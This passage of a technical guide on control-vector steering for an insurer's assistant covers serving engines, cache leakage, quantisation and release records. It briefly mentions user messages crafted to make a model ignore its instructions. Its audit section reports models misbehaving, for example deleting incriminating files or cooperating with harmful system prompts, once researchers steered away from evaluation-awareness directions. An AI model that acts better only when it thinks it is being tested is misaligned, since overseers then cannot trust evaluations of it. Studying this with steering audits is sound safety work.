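The suppression results in RePS are a better argument for steering. Users wrote messages designed to make the model ignore its instructions, and these attacks defeated a prompt but not the trained intervention. This is plausible, since a customer can add text that contradicts an instruction in the context but can't use text to stop the software from adding a vector. But the result concerns trained interventions, and the customer's words still affect everything else the model computes, so the insurer would have to test its own vector against such attacks.

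### Free-form summaries, and combining both methods

AxBench rewards a model for inserting a concept. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested something closer to the insurer's task of changing how a model writes while keeping the facts. They had 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity from 100 pairs each, and compared them with prompt instructions.

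Steering worked for everything except toxicity, which appeared only at strengths that ruined the text. These are the average sentiment scores for news summaries by the smallest Llama model, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Intervention | Toward negative | Toward positive |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Vector at strength 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Vector at strength 2 | −0.55 | 0.79 |

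With a neutral prompt and no vector, the score was −0.08. On larger models, prompting matched steering. Even on this small model, an instruction did better than the vector at making the language more complex, and complexity is probably the closest of these properties to formality.

Above a strength of about 2, summary quality fell substantially. The models first invented facts that suited the vector, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then began to repeat words. Sentiment vectors caused more invention than readability vectors. For an insurer, invented facts are more dangerous than repetition. A customer would notice a reply that repeats itself, but an assistant steered toward warmth might wrongly tell a customer that the company has approved their claim, and the customer would have no reason to doubt it.

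Prompts had almost no effect on quality. Combining a prompt with a vector gave the best results. With a matching instruction, Gemma 12B reached sentiment scores of about ±0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5. The combination can do more damage than the vector alone at the same strength, so it is only better at a lower strength. *Steer Like the LLM* also found that adding steering to a prompt consistently improved instruction following, with some loss of coherence in some models.

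Braun and colleagues used automatic measures of quality, which can miss subtle fabrications, and they did not search thoroughly for the best layers. Their conclusion still seems the most useful one for the insurer. The prompt should provide most of the steering, and a weak vector can add what the prompt doesn't achieve.

### Storing a push in the weights

Steering and fine-tuning overlap, because adding some control vectors is equivalent to changing the model's weights. Suppose the MLP block at layer 15 computes Wg + b, where g holds the activations of its neurons and b is a constant vector called the bias. Adding a control vector v, scaled by α, to the residual stream after that layer has the same effect as replacing b with b + αv. Many models, including those of the LLaMA design, have no bias there, so the engineer would have to add one.

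A control vector stored in a bias term adds no computation if the model already has that bias. But it acts at the same strength on every token of every request, including the prompt, so it can't reproduce steering that starts at the last prompt token.

If the push depends on the activation, it can become a change to W itself. To stop a block from writing along a direction v̂ of length 1, replace W with

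W − v̂(v̂ᵀW)

Suppose v̂ is (0, 1) and W has rows (2, 1) and (3, −1). The formula sets the second row of W to zero. For g = (1, 1), this changes the block's output from (3, 2) to (3, 0). This is a rank-one edit, the smallest kind of low-rank change.

A rank-one LoRA correction has the form vaᵀ. It acts as a control vector, adding v to the block's output at a strength a · g that depends linearly on the block's input g. If a is (1, −1), the strength is 2 for g = (3, 1) and zero for g = (1, 1). A rank-8 correction adds eight such vectors. *WAQS* absorbs a wider class of interventions, affine steering, into the weights. Affine steering combines a linear change of the activation with the addition of a constant vector.

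The insurer's floor can't be expressed as a single matrix because it adds nothing above the limit and an increasing amount below it, which no linear function can do. A trigger with a threshold isn't linear either, so both have to run as separate operations.

Fine-tuning can also produce a direction for a trait. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes two copies of a model on replies written under opposite system prompts, leaving the prompts out of the training data. The difference between the two sets of trained weights gives a direction in weight space, much as contrastive pairs give one in activation space.

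### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT described how they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repair Qwen3.5-0.8B by editing its weights. The smaller model often got stuck repeating itself on mathematics problems. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra could read and change the weights through Python and run the model on training problems for up to 50 rounds. Without using gradients, it traced the loops to a direction that the MLP blocks of layers 15 and 19 wrote into the residual stream. It weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total.

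| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| MATH-500, answers cut off at 32,768 tokens | 93 | 33.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), correct | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 21.0 | 62.3 |

Astra's edit is close to removing part of a direction from two blocks and storing the result in the weights. Removing a direction from a block's whole output matrix would normally change a few million weights even in a model this small, so the edit was probably narrower. An engineer could get a similar effect at run time by reducing the same direction in the two blocks' outputs. Adding a constant vector would be a cruder repair, because it would shift the activations by the same amount even when the model wasn't looping.

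The MIT researchers think the edit removed an obstacle to abilities the model already had, and that such edits may not be able to create new ones. The MATH-500 results support this. Before the edit, only 7% of answers finished and 7.9% were correct, so most of the wrong answers were unfinished. Afterwards, about 67% finished and 48.1% were correct, mostly because the model reached an answer more often.

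On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the method raised the MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), the model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra could not be traced to one local fault. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, suggests in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra could do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people.

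The cause of the failure seems to matter more in choosing a method than where the correction is stored. If one direction causes the failure, a small edit or a control vector may be enough. If the model makes many unrelated mistakes, it needs training or better information in its prompt.

### Arguments for and against control vectors

The best argument for a control vector is its adjustable strength, α. If replies are slightly too casual, an engineer can raise α a little, whereas adding "be slightly more formal" to the prompt may do nothing or too much. But output quality falls at high strengths, so she can't use the whole range, and she has to test the setting she picks. Most companies need only one good setting and will rarely change it.

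A vector also uses no prompt tokens, which helps if the context is nearly full or every user has a different long instruction. With one shared instruction and a prefix cache, it saves little, and it adds its own overhead in the serving engine.

Software can quickly switch to a different control vector or prompt for each request, and several serving engines can also switch LoRA adapters. A vector takes up about a thousandth of the space of the adapter described above, but both are tiny compared with the model. The difference would matter to a company that stored separate settings for a million users.

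Prompting often matches or beats steering, and steering has reliability problems that may not show up in average results. The two can also be used together. A weak vector can strengthen a prompt, and its effect may persist when a user argues with the instruction. This is a good reason to add a vector only if the prompt alone has failed a test.

Providers of hosted models seldom expose activations, which rules out control vectors for many companies. A company can use them with an open-weight model instead, but hosting one is a large commitment that a slightly more formal tone wouldn't justify. The insurer already runs its own model, so it wouldn't need to take on that commitment.

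### A decision procedure for the insurer

1. Write down what the replies must do and which test they must pass.
2. If the model lacks information, put the information in the prompt.
3. Revise the prompt, with a few examples, until it passes or stops improving. If it passes, stop.
4. If there is no access to activations, use the provider's fine-tuning or check the text with separate software.
5. If the remaining failures are a matter of degree in a property that runs through the whole reply, add a weak control vector and test it together with the prompt.
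6. If they depend on distinctions between cases, collect examples of those cases and fine-tune.
7. If the chosen push is the same for every request and fits a bias or a matrix, consider storing it in the weights.

For the formal register, the engineer first adds two examples of chatty messages with formal replies to the prompt. Suppose that on 300 new messages, 17 replies still score below 70, which is over her limit of 15. Suppose also that most of the 17 start formally and become less formal toward the end. A vector suits this kind of failure, so she adds the low floor, which had hardly affected refusals of harmful requests in the earlier test. If the combination leaves nine replies below 70 and meets her other limits, she can use it. If the prompt alone had left 14, she should have stopped there.

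The rule about legal advice depends on what the customer is asking for, so a single steering vector suits it badly. In the earlier test with her trigger and refusal vector, the model wrongly refused some difficult messages like "My solicitor needs my claim number." She should start with an instruction and examples of messages that do and don't ask for legal advice. If that fails, she can keep the trigger and drop the refusal vector. When the trigger fires, the software would add a sentence after the customer's message telling the model to decline legal advice but help with the claim. After a false alarm, the model could still help a customer who only wants a claim number, whereas the refusal vector would push it to decline.

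If this also fails, she can fine-tune with LoRA on a few hundred reviewed replies, including many to difficult messages. From these, the model would learn to distinguish mentioning a solicitor from asking for legal advice as the company does, a distinction that any fixed direction is unlikely to capture.

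## Running control vectors in a serving engine

In research code, adding a control vector takes a few lines. The engineer attaches a hook to layer 15 that adds αv to all of the layer's output. This works because she is the only user. In production, the insurer's assistant handles many conversations at once, and the techniques that make the serving engine fast leave no obvious place for her hook.

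### Many requests in one tensor

A GPU generating a reply for one user spends most of its time loading weights from memory, so it can generate replies for dozens of users in nearly the same time. Engines such as vLLM exploit this with continuous batching. Before every forward pass, the engine assembles a new batch, adding new requests and removing finished ones. It flattens the batch into one tensor with a row for each token (Blum et al.). Prompts in prefill and replies in decode share this tensor.

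Suppose three requests share a pass. Customers A and B are partway through receiving replies, so each contributes one token. Customer C has just sent a 200-token prompt. The tensor has 202 rows of 4,096 numbers, with row 0 belonging to A, row 1 to B, and rows 2 to 201 to C. The research hook would add the vector to all 202 rows. If only A's reply needs steering, the engine must add it to row 0 and no others. In the next pass, A's reply may have ended, so row 0 may belong to B.

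The insurer needs this bookkeeping even if it wants every reply to be formal. It steers from the last prompt token onward, so 199 of C's rows have to stay unchanged. Engines also process long prompts in chunks over several passes, so C's last row in this pass may not be the last prompt token. And if the claims department uses the same model to summarise documents, its requests shouldn't get the vector.

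*vLLM-lens*, a plug-in for vLLM by Alan Cooney, uses a hook to find which rows belong to each request. Each request carries its own settings, including the vector, layers, scale and any particular token positions. The plug-in sends the vector to the process that runs each GPU. On every pass, the hook reads two lists that vLLM keeps. One gives the order of the requests in the batch, and the other gives the row where each begins, here 0, 1 and 2, with 202 marking the end. The hook uses these lists to find that A has row 0, then adds A's vector to that row. Other requests in the same batch can use different vectors or none.

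### Steering inside a CUDA graph

A forward pass consists of many short GPU programs, called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one at a time. During decode, each kernel is so short that the GPU can finish it before the CPU has launched the next. Engines avoid this wait by recording the whole sequence once as a CUDA graph and replaying it with a single launch. The recording fixes the operations, tensor shapes and memory addresses. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026), which describes a system for reproducible inference, gives the example of an engine that adds one dummy token to a 31-token batch so that it can replay a graph recorded for 32.

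An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, but replaying a recorded graph repeats only the GPU operations. If the engine recorded a graph with the hook in place, the hook would run only during the recording, and every replay would steer the rows selected then. To run the hook on each pass, the engine has to launch kernels individually, in what is called eager mode, which makes hooks slow.

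ORIGAMI, the system by Blum and colleagues, makes the steering part of the recording:

1. Before service starts, a compiler inserts a steering kernel at the chosen layers, and the engine records it along with the rest of the model.
2. The system reserves a fixed area of GPU memory for a bitmask, which has one bit for each pair of request and application. (An application here is any function that steers or monitors the model.)
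3. Before each pass, the system fills in the bits for the current batch.
4. The steering kernel looks up the bits and changes only the rows of requests whose bit is 1.

With one application for formality and another for refusals, A's bits might be 11, B's 10 and C's 00. The contents of the bitmask change on every pass, but its address doesn't, so the recorded graph stays valid. Conditional steering can use the same approach. The kernel that tests the activation at layer 12 writes its result to GPU memory, and the kernels at layers 15 to 23 read it from there without involving the CPU.

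An operator can also turn an application off for everyone. ORIGAMI disables the application's kernels in the recorded graph between two passes, which takes microseconds. Restarting vLLM instead took 28 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 60 seconds with larger models such as Qwen3-32B. About 70% of that time went into recording CUDA graphs. During a restart, no customer gets an answer, and requests in progress lose their KV caches.

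ORIGAMI is still a prototype. Someone has to place the insertion points by hand for each new model architecture, and the system doesn't check whether a user's own kernels are safe to record. It also doesn't strictly separate the memory of different applications.

IBM's plug-in, *vLLM Hook v1*, likewise builds steering into the CUDA graphs by default and keeps ordinary hooks as an option for eager mode. The paper claims "a small decoding overhead" but gives no figure. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) timed an earlier version with Phi-3 Mini, which took 2.672 seconds on plain vLLM and 2.712 seconds with steering, an increase of 1.5%. The same steering with the Hugging Face library took 25.122 seconds. Ko and Chen don't say whether the plain run used CUDA graphs. If it didn't, the 1.5% leaves out the largest slowdown caused by using hooks.

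EasySteer, the framework by Xu and colleagues, now also has an in-graph mode, but only for simple steering with a single vector. For anything more complicated, it can use a split mode, in which the engine records the model in pieces and runs the steering from Python between them.

This affects the insurer's choice between a fixed addition and a floor. A fixed addition fits any of these designs. A floor requires computing each row's projection first, so EasySteer would probably run it in split mode. In ORIGAMI, the engineer could write the floor as her own kernel, which would need only one dot product and one addition per row, both on the GPU.

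### Measured overhead

Steering adds very little arithmetic. Scaling and adding a vector at all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 262,000 operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for the model itself. The measured overhead comes from extra kernel launches, memory traffic and lost optimisations.

These are the published losses of throughput, the number of tokens that the system processes per second, compared with vLLM without steering:

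| System and intervention | Model and GPU | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ORIGAMI, one application at a time, average | Four models, 8 to 123 billion parameters, A100 | 1.84 |
| ORIGAMI, six applications at once | Llama-3.1-8B, A100 | 9.7 |
| EasySteer, one layer | Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters, A6000 | 4.2–10.3 |
| EasySteer, all 28 layers | Same | 6.5–12.3 |
| EasySteer, three vectors at all layers | Same | 9.4–18.9 |
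| EasySteer in split mode, as ORIGAMI's developers measured it | Llama-3.1-8B, A100 | Up to 39 |

Blum and colleagues ran most of their tests on two A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and used eight for the largest model. Their baseline was vLLM 0.11.1 with CUDA graphs. They sent 250 prompts at once, so the engine was always full. For single applications, each request had 512 input and 128 output tokens. The loss grew with the number of layers an application touched. Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some applications than with none, which they traced to a change in how data lined up in memory, so differences of about one percentage point mean little. Their result for six applications is also uncertain, because the speeds they report, 6,815 and 7,435 tokens a second, work out to a loss of 8.3%.

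Xu and colleagues steered with vectors of zeros so that the answers kept their normal length and the comparison measured only speed. In each range, the smaller loss is for outputs of up to 2,048 tokens and the larger is for outputs of up to 128. Steering one layer reduced speed almost as much as steering all 28, so most of the overhead came from enabling steering, regardless of the number of layers.

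Steering slows generation much more in libraries that researchers use for experiments. On Llama-3.1-8B, Blum and colleagues found that steering one layer lengthened the time between tokens by 1.2% with ORIGAMI, 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. If plain vLLM took 10 milliseconds per token, a 150-token reply would take about 1.5 seconds with either plain vLLM or ORIGAMI, 3.8 seconds with NNsight and 8.1 seconds with TransformerLens. EasySteer in eager mode lengthened the time between tokens by 148% to 510% in four applications that were more complicated.

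Each team measured its own system on a workload it chose. The figures for EasySteer's split and eager modes come from a competitor, although that competitor found EasySteer's in-graph mode about as fast as ORIGAMI. Readers can't use the table to rank the two systems, because the models and GPUs differ. The insurer's engineer can get a better estimate by replaying an hour of her own traffic with steering on and off.

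Suppose each GPU handles 10,000 tokens a second without steering, and a company needs to handle a million tokens a second. It would need 100 GPUs without steering, 102 with a 1.84% loss of throughput, and 164 with a 39% loss.

The insurer's 10,000 replies a day, at 150 tokens each, average only about 17 generated tokens a second, so one GPU is probably enough even in split mode. Its customers would notice the delay, though, because split mode raised the time between tokens by up to 68%, which would stretch a reply from 1.5 seconds to about 2.5.

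Control vectors take little memory. Each vector is 8 KB, so a full set for 32 layers takes 256 KB, and full sets for a thousand clients would take about 256 MB. Sparse autoencoders, which some companies run as monitors, are far larger. In one of Blum and colleagues' tests, five autoencoders took 11.5 GB on each GPU, which left less room for the KV cache. With these loaded, the engine could serve about 35 requests at once, compared with about 50 after the system switched them off and reclaimed their memory.

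### How steering gets into the cache

Steering can slow down a serving engine. It can also leave traces in the KV cache that affect requests nobody meant to steer, which is harder to notice than a slowdown.

The engine computes a token's keys and values at each layer from the residual stream that enters the layer. In a 32-layer model, adding a vector to a token after layer 15 therefore changes its keys and values only at layers 16 to 32. Every later token attends to these changed keys and values, which is part of how steering works.

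Most engines also keep a prefix cache, so requests that begin with the same text share its keys and values. Because these depend on all the preceding tokens, as *Mirage* (2026) explains, the two texts have to match from the very first token. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page of its documentation, the engine divides the text into blocks of, say, 16 tokens and gives each full block a key. It computes the key from three things:

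- the key of the preceding block
- the tokens in the block
- extras such as the identity of a LoRA adapter, a fingerprint of any image, and an optional "salt" that the sender chooses.

The documentation says that prefix caching doesn't change a model's outputs. This is true as long as the cache key covers everything that affects the cached attention keys and values. A control vector affects them, but the documentation lists no steering settings among the extra values in the cache key, so applying a vector doesn't change the key.

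Suppose the insurer also runs the assistant for a broker whose customers prefer a casual tone. Both versions start with the same 400-token system prompt, and the insurer's version adds the formality vector to every token.

1. A request from one of the insurer's customers arrives. The engine processes the system prompt with the vector and gets altered keys and values from layer 16 on.
2. It stores them as 25 blocks, under keys that depend only on the text.
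3. A request from one of the broker's customers arrives. It begins with the same 400 tokens, so the engine finds the 25 blocks and reuses them.
4. The reply to the broker's customer attends to the altered blocks, and it may come out more formal although its own steering is off.

If the broker's customer writes first, the error is reversed. The insurer's customer gets an unsteered system prompt, so the push toward formality is weaker than what the engineer tested. Which error occurs depends on who wrote first and how long the engine kept the blocks. Rerunning a single request on an idle server won't reproduce either error.

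This account follows from how the cache works, and Blum and colleagues' benchmarks don't measure how often it happens. There is good evidence that altered cache entries alone can change a reply, because some researchers deliberately steer models that way. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, and doesn't intervene in later passes. The paper argues that this avoids the build-up from adding a vector at every step. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) adds vectors only to the cached values, because in its method, arithmetic on the keys would destroy the token position information they contain. It adds the vectors while building the cache, so steering adds no computation during inference.

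The problem also arises within a single conversation. *SwiftCache* (2026) describes how each turn of a chat is a separate request that repeats the whole conversation so far. vLLM caches the blocks of generated replies too. Suppose the software steers the model's first reply to a customer toward a refusal because she asked about suing her landlord. In her second message she asks for her claim number, and the steering is off. If the engine still has the blocks from the first reply, it reuses their altered keys and values, so part of the steering's effect carries over. If it has discarded them, it processes the first reply again without steering, and that part of the effect disappears.

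The second case is the harmful one for the formal register. The software steers only from the last prompt token onward, so when the engine recomputes old replies, it normally processes them as prompt text, without steering. A customer who answers within a minute would get the full effect of earlier steering, while one who comes back after lunch would get less. The damage should be limited because the old replies still read formally.

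Steered blocks can also move between machines. A vLLM post on tiered offloading (2026) describes how instances can share KV caches directly or through networked storage. If the receiving instance identifies blocks by their text alone, it could load steered blocks even if it has no steering software installed.

### Keeping caches apart

The most direct fix is to include the steering settings in the cache key. In vLLM, an engineer can do this without changing the engine by sending a salt, such as "formality-v3, layer 15, floor 2.5", with each request. vLLM includes the salt in the first block's key, and each later key depends on the one before it, so only requests with the same salt can share blocks.

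Each distinct setting needs extra storage and computation. In a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B, the keys and values of one token take 32 × 2 × 1,024 numbers at 2 bytes each, or 128 KB. A 400-token system prompt therefore takes about 52 MB, and storing a copy for each of 20 settings takes about 1 GB. The engine also has to process the prompt once for each setting. This overhead would be small for an insurer with two settings. If a company computed a separate strength for every user and steered the prompt with it, users would share almost none of the cached keys and values.

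A salt also has to be set before the request starts, while a conditional test decides during the request whether to steer. The engineer could change the salt for the next turn, but that would change every key, and the engine would have to recompute the whole conversation, including the unsteered system prompt. Recording the settings in the key of each steered block would be better because the earlier keys would stay the same, but she would have to modify vLLM, as documented, to do this.

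Another remedy is to steer only generated tokens, which leaves the shared system prompt unsteered so everyone can reuse it. Starting at the last prompt token is nearly as safe, since that token comes after the customer's own message. However, the intervention is weaker than steering every token, and the difference between turns remains. The software could remove that difference by tracking which tokens the assistant wrote and steering them again whenever the engine recomputes them.

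A company can also run steered and unsteered traffic on separate instances, each with its own cache. This is simple and hard to get wrong, but each instance needs its own copy of the weights, and idle capacity in one can't be used for the other's traffic. The caches can also hold duplicate data. In a post on an external cache called PegaFlow, vLLM (2026) describes how eight instances of Qwen3-8B on one machine can store the same system prompt eight times.

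ORIGAMI needs one of these arrangements for mixed traffic because, according to Blum and colleagues, it doesn't yet support different applications for requests that share a prefix cache. Giving each combination of applications its own salt might avoid this problem, but they don't report testing this.

For the insurer, a salt for each version and a floor that starts at the last prompt token look sufficient. The engineer can check this setup by sending a steered request, then sending the same text unsteered and comparing the unsteered result with one from a freshly started engine. She should turn off random sampling and compare token probabilities as well as words, because a small leak may not change any word in a short reply.

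The prefix cache also helps with the rule about legal advice. The insurer planned to have the trigger add a sentence to the prompt when a customer asks for it. The software can run the original prompt, check the activation at the last token, and resend the request with the extra sentence if the trigger fires. The engine reuses the blocks up to the end of the customer's message and computes little more than the new sentence. The trigger should depend only on the last token's activation, because the engine doesn't compute activations for cached tokens. A test that averaged activations over the whole prompt would fail when part of the prompt came from the cache.

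### Several GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU. With tensor parallelism, the engine divides each layer's matrices between GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a block's output, and the GPUs then exchange and add up their parts, so they all have the same residual stream.

Under tensor parallelism, the vector has to be added on every GPU, after the GPUs exchange and sum their partial outputs. Suppose two GPUs contribute 3 and 4 to one entry of a block's output, for a total of 7, and the vector should add 2. Adding 2 on both GPUs after the exchange gives 9 on each. Adding 2 to each part before the exchange gives 5 + 6 = 11, because the vector is counted twice. Adding 2 on only one GPU after the exchange leaves the two with different residual streams. *vLLM-lens* steers on all GPUs but copies activations for monitoring from only one, since they are identical on each. Blum and colleagues used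 tensor parallelism in their main tests, so the speed of steering under it is well measured.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs or machines, so the software has to send the vector for layer 15 to whichever GPU runs that layer. *vLLM-lens* supports this too. Conditional steering would be more awkward. If layers 1 to 16 are on one GPU and the rest on another, the first GPU has to send the result of a test at layer 12 along with the activations so that the second can steer layers 17 to 23. This difficulty is inferred from the design, not from a reported fault.

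In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of several networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Blum and colleagues ran their applications on one such model, Mixtral-8x7B, with similarly low overhead. They also ran an application that steers the router's scores directly, which EasySteer's in-graph mode can't do.

Those tests measured speed, not the effect on replies. In principle, replies could change less smoothly with α than in an ordinary model. Suppose the router picks the two highest-scoring experts, and the scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4. If a control vector raises the third score by 0.2, the token goes to the first and third experts instead of the first and second, so a slightly larger α could cause a sudden change. If the vector sends many tokens to the same expert, the GPU that holds it may also become a bottleneck. An engineer who moves to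 a mixture-of-experts model should test more values of α than before and watch how evenly the experts share the work.

### Quantised weights and draft models

Companies often quantise a model to save memory, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The residual stream usually stays at 16 bits, so adding the control vector works as before, but rounding the weights slightly changes the activations. This will probably affect the vector's direction less than a floor or a trigger's threshold, which depend on exact values. The insurer's engineer should build the vector and set the limits on the quantised model that will run in production.

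Some engines round the activations before each matrix multiplication. If they use 8 bits and one scale for the whole vector, the largest entry determines how coarsely all the others are rounded. With 127 steps on each side of zero, the steps are about 0.03 apart when the largest entry is 4. If steering raises that entry to 12, they are about 0.09 apart, and small differences between the other entries disappear. This is inferred from how quantisation works, so an engineer would have to measure whether it matters.

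Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to guess the next few tokens, which the main model checks in a single pass. The standard rule for accepting guesses ensures that the text follows the main model's probabilities. Steering the main model therefore still works when the draft model is unsteered, as long as the engine adds the vector to the main model's hidden states for all the guessed tokens.

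The likely cost is speed. An unsteered draft model keeps suggesting "Hey" and "no worries", and the steered main model keeps rejecting them. If each guess has an independent probability a of passing, and the draft model guesses four tokens at a time, the main model produces an average of

(1 − a⁵) / (1 − a)

tokens per pass. With a = 0.8 this is 3.36 tokens. If steering lowers a to 0.6, it is 2.31, or 31% fewer. That would be far more than ORIGAMI's average overhead, and a benchmark without a draft model would miss it. These acceptance rates are invented, so the engineer should log the real ones with steering on and off. If they fall sharply, she could train the draft model on steered replies.

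According to IBM's *vLLM.hook* project page, vLLM's built-in way of exporting activations for monitoring also requires loading a draft model, which leaves less memory for the KV cache.

### Why identical requests can get different replies

The same request can get different replies at different times, even with random sampling switched off and no cache problems. This complicates any comparison between steered and unsteered runs.

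Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard 16-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, because the computer rounds away each 1, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050.

Zhao and colleagues explain how this makes a reply depend on other customers' requests. To sum four numbers a, b, c and d for a single token, a GPU may compute a + b on one processor and c + d on another, so that both have work. When the batch has more tokens, each processor may handle whole tokens and add each token's four numbers in sequence. The batch size therefore changes the order of additions and the last digits of the result. Usually this has no visible effect, but if two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one is chosen, and the reply continues from a different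 word.

A threshold can turn the same small difference into a larger one. If a message's similarity to the condition vector is very close to θ, the trigger may fire when the server is quiet and stay off when it is busy. A floor is less sensitive because a tiny change in the projection changes the push only slightly.

Engineers can force the GPU to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but then it can't use the fastest method for each batch. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one decode step for 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4, and throughput fell by up to 74%. At a 74% loss, a company that needed 100 GPUs for a million tokens a second would need 385.

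CORUN provides the same reproducibility with less slowdown. It processes each prompt alone and pads every decode batch to a fixed size, 256 in the tests, so that the GPU always uses the same method. With this padding, the decode step took 32.6 milliseconds. On three large models, throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with the fixed order of additions. CORUN suits offline work in which most of the 256 places are full. With a single active request, it was slower than the fixed order once the padding exceeded 64 places. Another system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, periodically checks it with a reproducible method, and rolls back if the check fails. It can limit this process to the requests that need reproducibility, so it adds little overhead when there are few of them.

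The insurer's customers don't need reproducible replies, but the engineer could use a reproducible mode when she compares versions of the vector. A changed word in the unsteered part of a conversation would then point to a cache or row error. She would still need to run her final tests at production settings, with normal batching and random sampling, because the trigger has to work under those conditions.

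## Releasing, monitoring and maintaining a control vector

The insurer's engineer now has a floor that passes her tests and a serving engine that can apply it. Before releasing it, she would like to copy what other companies do, but they have disclosed very little about steering models that customers use every day.

### What companies have disclosed

The best-known public example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It was open to the public in May 2024 (Willison, 2024) as a research demonstration and stayed online for 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. Anthropic wanted the effect to be obvious, so the demonstration is weak evidence that steering can make a small adjustment without harming the answers.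 *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a later attempt to explain its success, reports that the best steering strength is about half the typical size of a layer's activations and that the usable range is narrow.

Ramp, which sells expense-management software, runs a public playground called Steer. A visitor names a concept, the software builds a vector from about 70 contrastive pairs, and the visitor chats with the steered model. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes it as an experimental project that earns no revenue. Ramp doesn't keep GPUs running for it around the clock, so a visitor may wait 5 to 12 seconds while the software restores the model from a snapshot. A wait that long would be unacceptable in a customer assistant, though it is tolerable in a playground.

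Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, came closest to selling steering to businesses. Its hosted service, Ember, gave developers access to the internals of models such as Llama 3.3 70B, and Goodfire named Rakuten and Apollo Research among the users. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, from November 2024, suggested that a business with ten customer segments could adjust a few features for each segment instead of maintaining ten prompts. A February 2026 notice on the same page states that Goodfire has deprecated the demo interface and the API, but doesn't give a reason. Goodfire's current product, Silico, is for training and debugging models, and the company's *Build AI models the way you write software* doesn't mention a steering API. Its *Our Series B* says Goodfire also works with customers to improve models and monitor them in production.

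These accounts don't establish that enterprise steering is common practice, because none of them describes a control vector that currently changes the answers a business gives its customers. Rakuten may have used Ember that way, but a company can also use such a service for research or monitoring. Other companies may steer their models without announcing it.

### Audits and probes

Anthropic uses steering to check its models before release. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers collected 14 vectors that seemed related to it, steered away from each at every token, and watched for misbehaviour.

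One evaluation had 100 prompts that gave the model an opportunity to do something unethical, such as deleting incriminating files. Without steering, the model never misbehaved, and it remarked more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers steered away from some of the vectors, it misbehaved on up to 8% or 9% of the prompts. Ten random features of the same norm produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the activations was probably not the only cause. However, none of the vectors produced misbehaviour in an evaluation about financial crime.

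Anthropic has repeated this kind of test on later models. Its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a similar increase and limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

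These audits apply steering to commercial models, but no customer reads the output. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers tuned the steering strengths to get the largest visible effect and excluded garbled transcripts from the analysis. The insurer wants the smallest strength that works, and it can't discard a garbled reply that a customer has already read.

The evidence for probes in production is better. Blum and colleagues report that Google's misuse probes, which Kramár and colleagues described in 2026, run in the public version of Gemini. Blum and colleagues also cite a system that uses sparse autoencoders to detect leaks of personal information. Anthropic's cascades of probes are weaker evidence because the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues describes an evaluation on production traffic, not a lasting deployment.

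Probes are easier to introduce than control vectors because their mistakes do less damage. A second classifier or a person can dismiss a probe's false alarm, but if a control vector makes a reply worse, the customer still receives it. The insurer's plan for legal questions is closer to a probe, since its trigger only adds a sentence to the prompt.

### The release record

A control vector only makes sense with the model and settings used to test it. The configuration file for *vLLM Hook v1* specifies the model, steering method, strength, layers and location of the vector file. An engineer can run the vector with these details, but she needs more information to decide whether she should.

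A model's name is a poor identifier because a fine-tuned copy can keep the old name. A hash is more reliable. It is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one weight gives a different code. The insurer's record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | formality-v3, with the approver's name and the date |
| Model | Hash of the quantised weights |
| Text format | Hashes of the tokenizer, chat template and system prompt |
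| Vector | Hash of the file and of the 150 pairs behind it |
| Operation | Floor of 2.5 at layer 15, from the last prompt token onward |
| Trigger | Condition vector at layer 12, threshold θ, added sentence |
| Engine | Versions of the serving engine and plug-in, cache salt |
| Tests | Result for every message, and the limits set beforehand |
| Fallback | Same model and prompt without the vector |

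When the engine starts, it should recompute the hashes and compare them with the record. If they differ, it should leave the vector off and alert the engineer.

### From shadow runs to full traffic

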